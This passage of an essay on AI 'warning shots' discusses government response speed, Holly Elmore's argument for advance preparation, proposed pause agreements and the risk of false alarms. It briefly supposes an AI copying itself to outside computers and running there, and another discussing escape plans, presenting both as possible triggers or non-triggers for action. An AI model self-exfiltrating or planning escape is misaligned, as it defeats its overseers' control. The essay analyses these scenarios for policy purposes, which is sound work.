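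The response to an unrelated scandal shows how much faster the government can move when it has the tools. On October 29, The New York Times reported that the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia had a close relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. Lau and colleagues don't say when work on the rule began, which may have been before the scandal. But the department already had chip export rules it could tighten, and lawmakers had several chip bills to revive. By contrast, advocates were still asking Congress to let the government halt the release of a catastrophically risky model.

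The attack on Hugging Face served as a warning mainly to the people closest to it. Within weeks, OpenAI changed how it trains and monitors its agents, roughly as Christiano's forecast of scandals followed by repairs predicts. But nearly five months after the attack, the federal government had set no binding limit on how capable a model a company may build or how quickly it may build one. Anyone counting on such a limit has to expect either a slower political response that eventually succeeds or a worse incident.

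### Preparing for the next warning

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects to waiting for a worse incident. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she describes a fantasy among her allies that small disasters will prove them right and bring easy support for their proposals. People often say that regulation is written in blood, but she argues that somebody also has to draft the rules and persuade people of the reasons for them beforehand, or the public won't know what the disaster means.

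Preparation is most useful for ambiguous events, where a small amount of earlier work might decide whether the response goes well or badly. It matters less after an unmistakable disaster, when the danger is obvious, or after a trivial one, when there is nothing to do. One reader of *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests getting politicians and military leaders to agree in advance that a certain event or demonstration would be a tipping point for action. Agreeing early helps because nobody yet knows whose company or party the event will embarrass.

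Such an agreement could be specific. For example, developers might all agree to stop training larger models for 60 days if two outside teams confirm that an AI has copied itself to computers outside its company and run there for a week. They would have to agree on what evidence is required and who could end the pause, neither of which OpenAI's present promise specifies.

As a modest start, more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety. They intend it to act quickly after an AI incident, assessing the causes and informing Congress's response. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to go further and halt all frontier AI development, to give Congress time to write good laws. It has launched a seven-figure campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

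Preparing for a warning also tempts people to find one. People who think the risk is enormous may exaggerate weak evidence because they expect that to save lives, and someone might deliberately provoke an incident. If each false alarm leads a fifth of the remaining audience to stop listening, only about a third are still listening after five. The people most worried about missing the real warning would then have helped cause the Lemoine effect before that warning came.

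Agreeing on what doesn't count as a warning shot would reduce this risk. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives some good candidates, such as an AI that occasionally writes insecure code, or one that discusses plans to escape after heavy prompting. A group that had publicly ruled these out would find it harder to raise an alarm over them later, and people would be more likely to listen when it raised one over something else.
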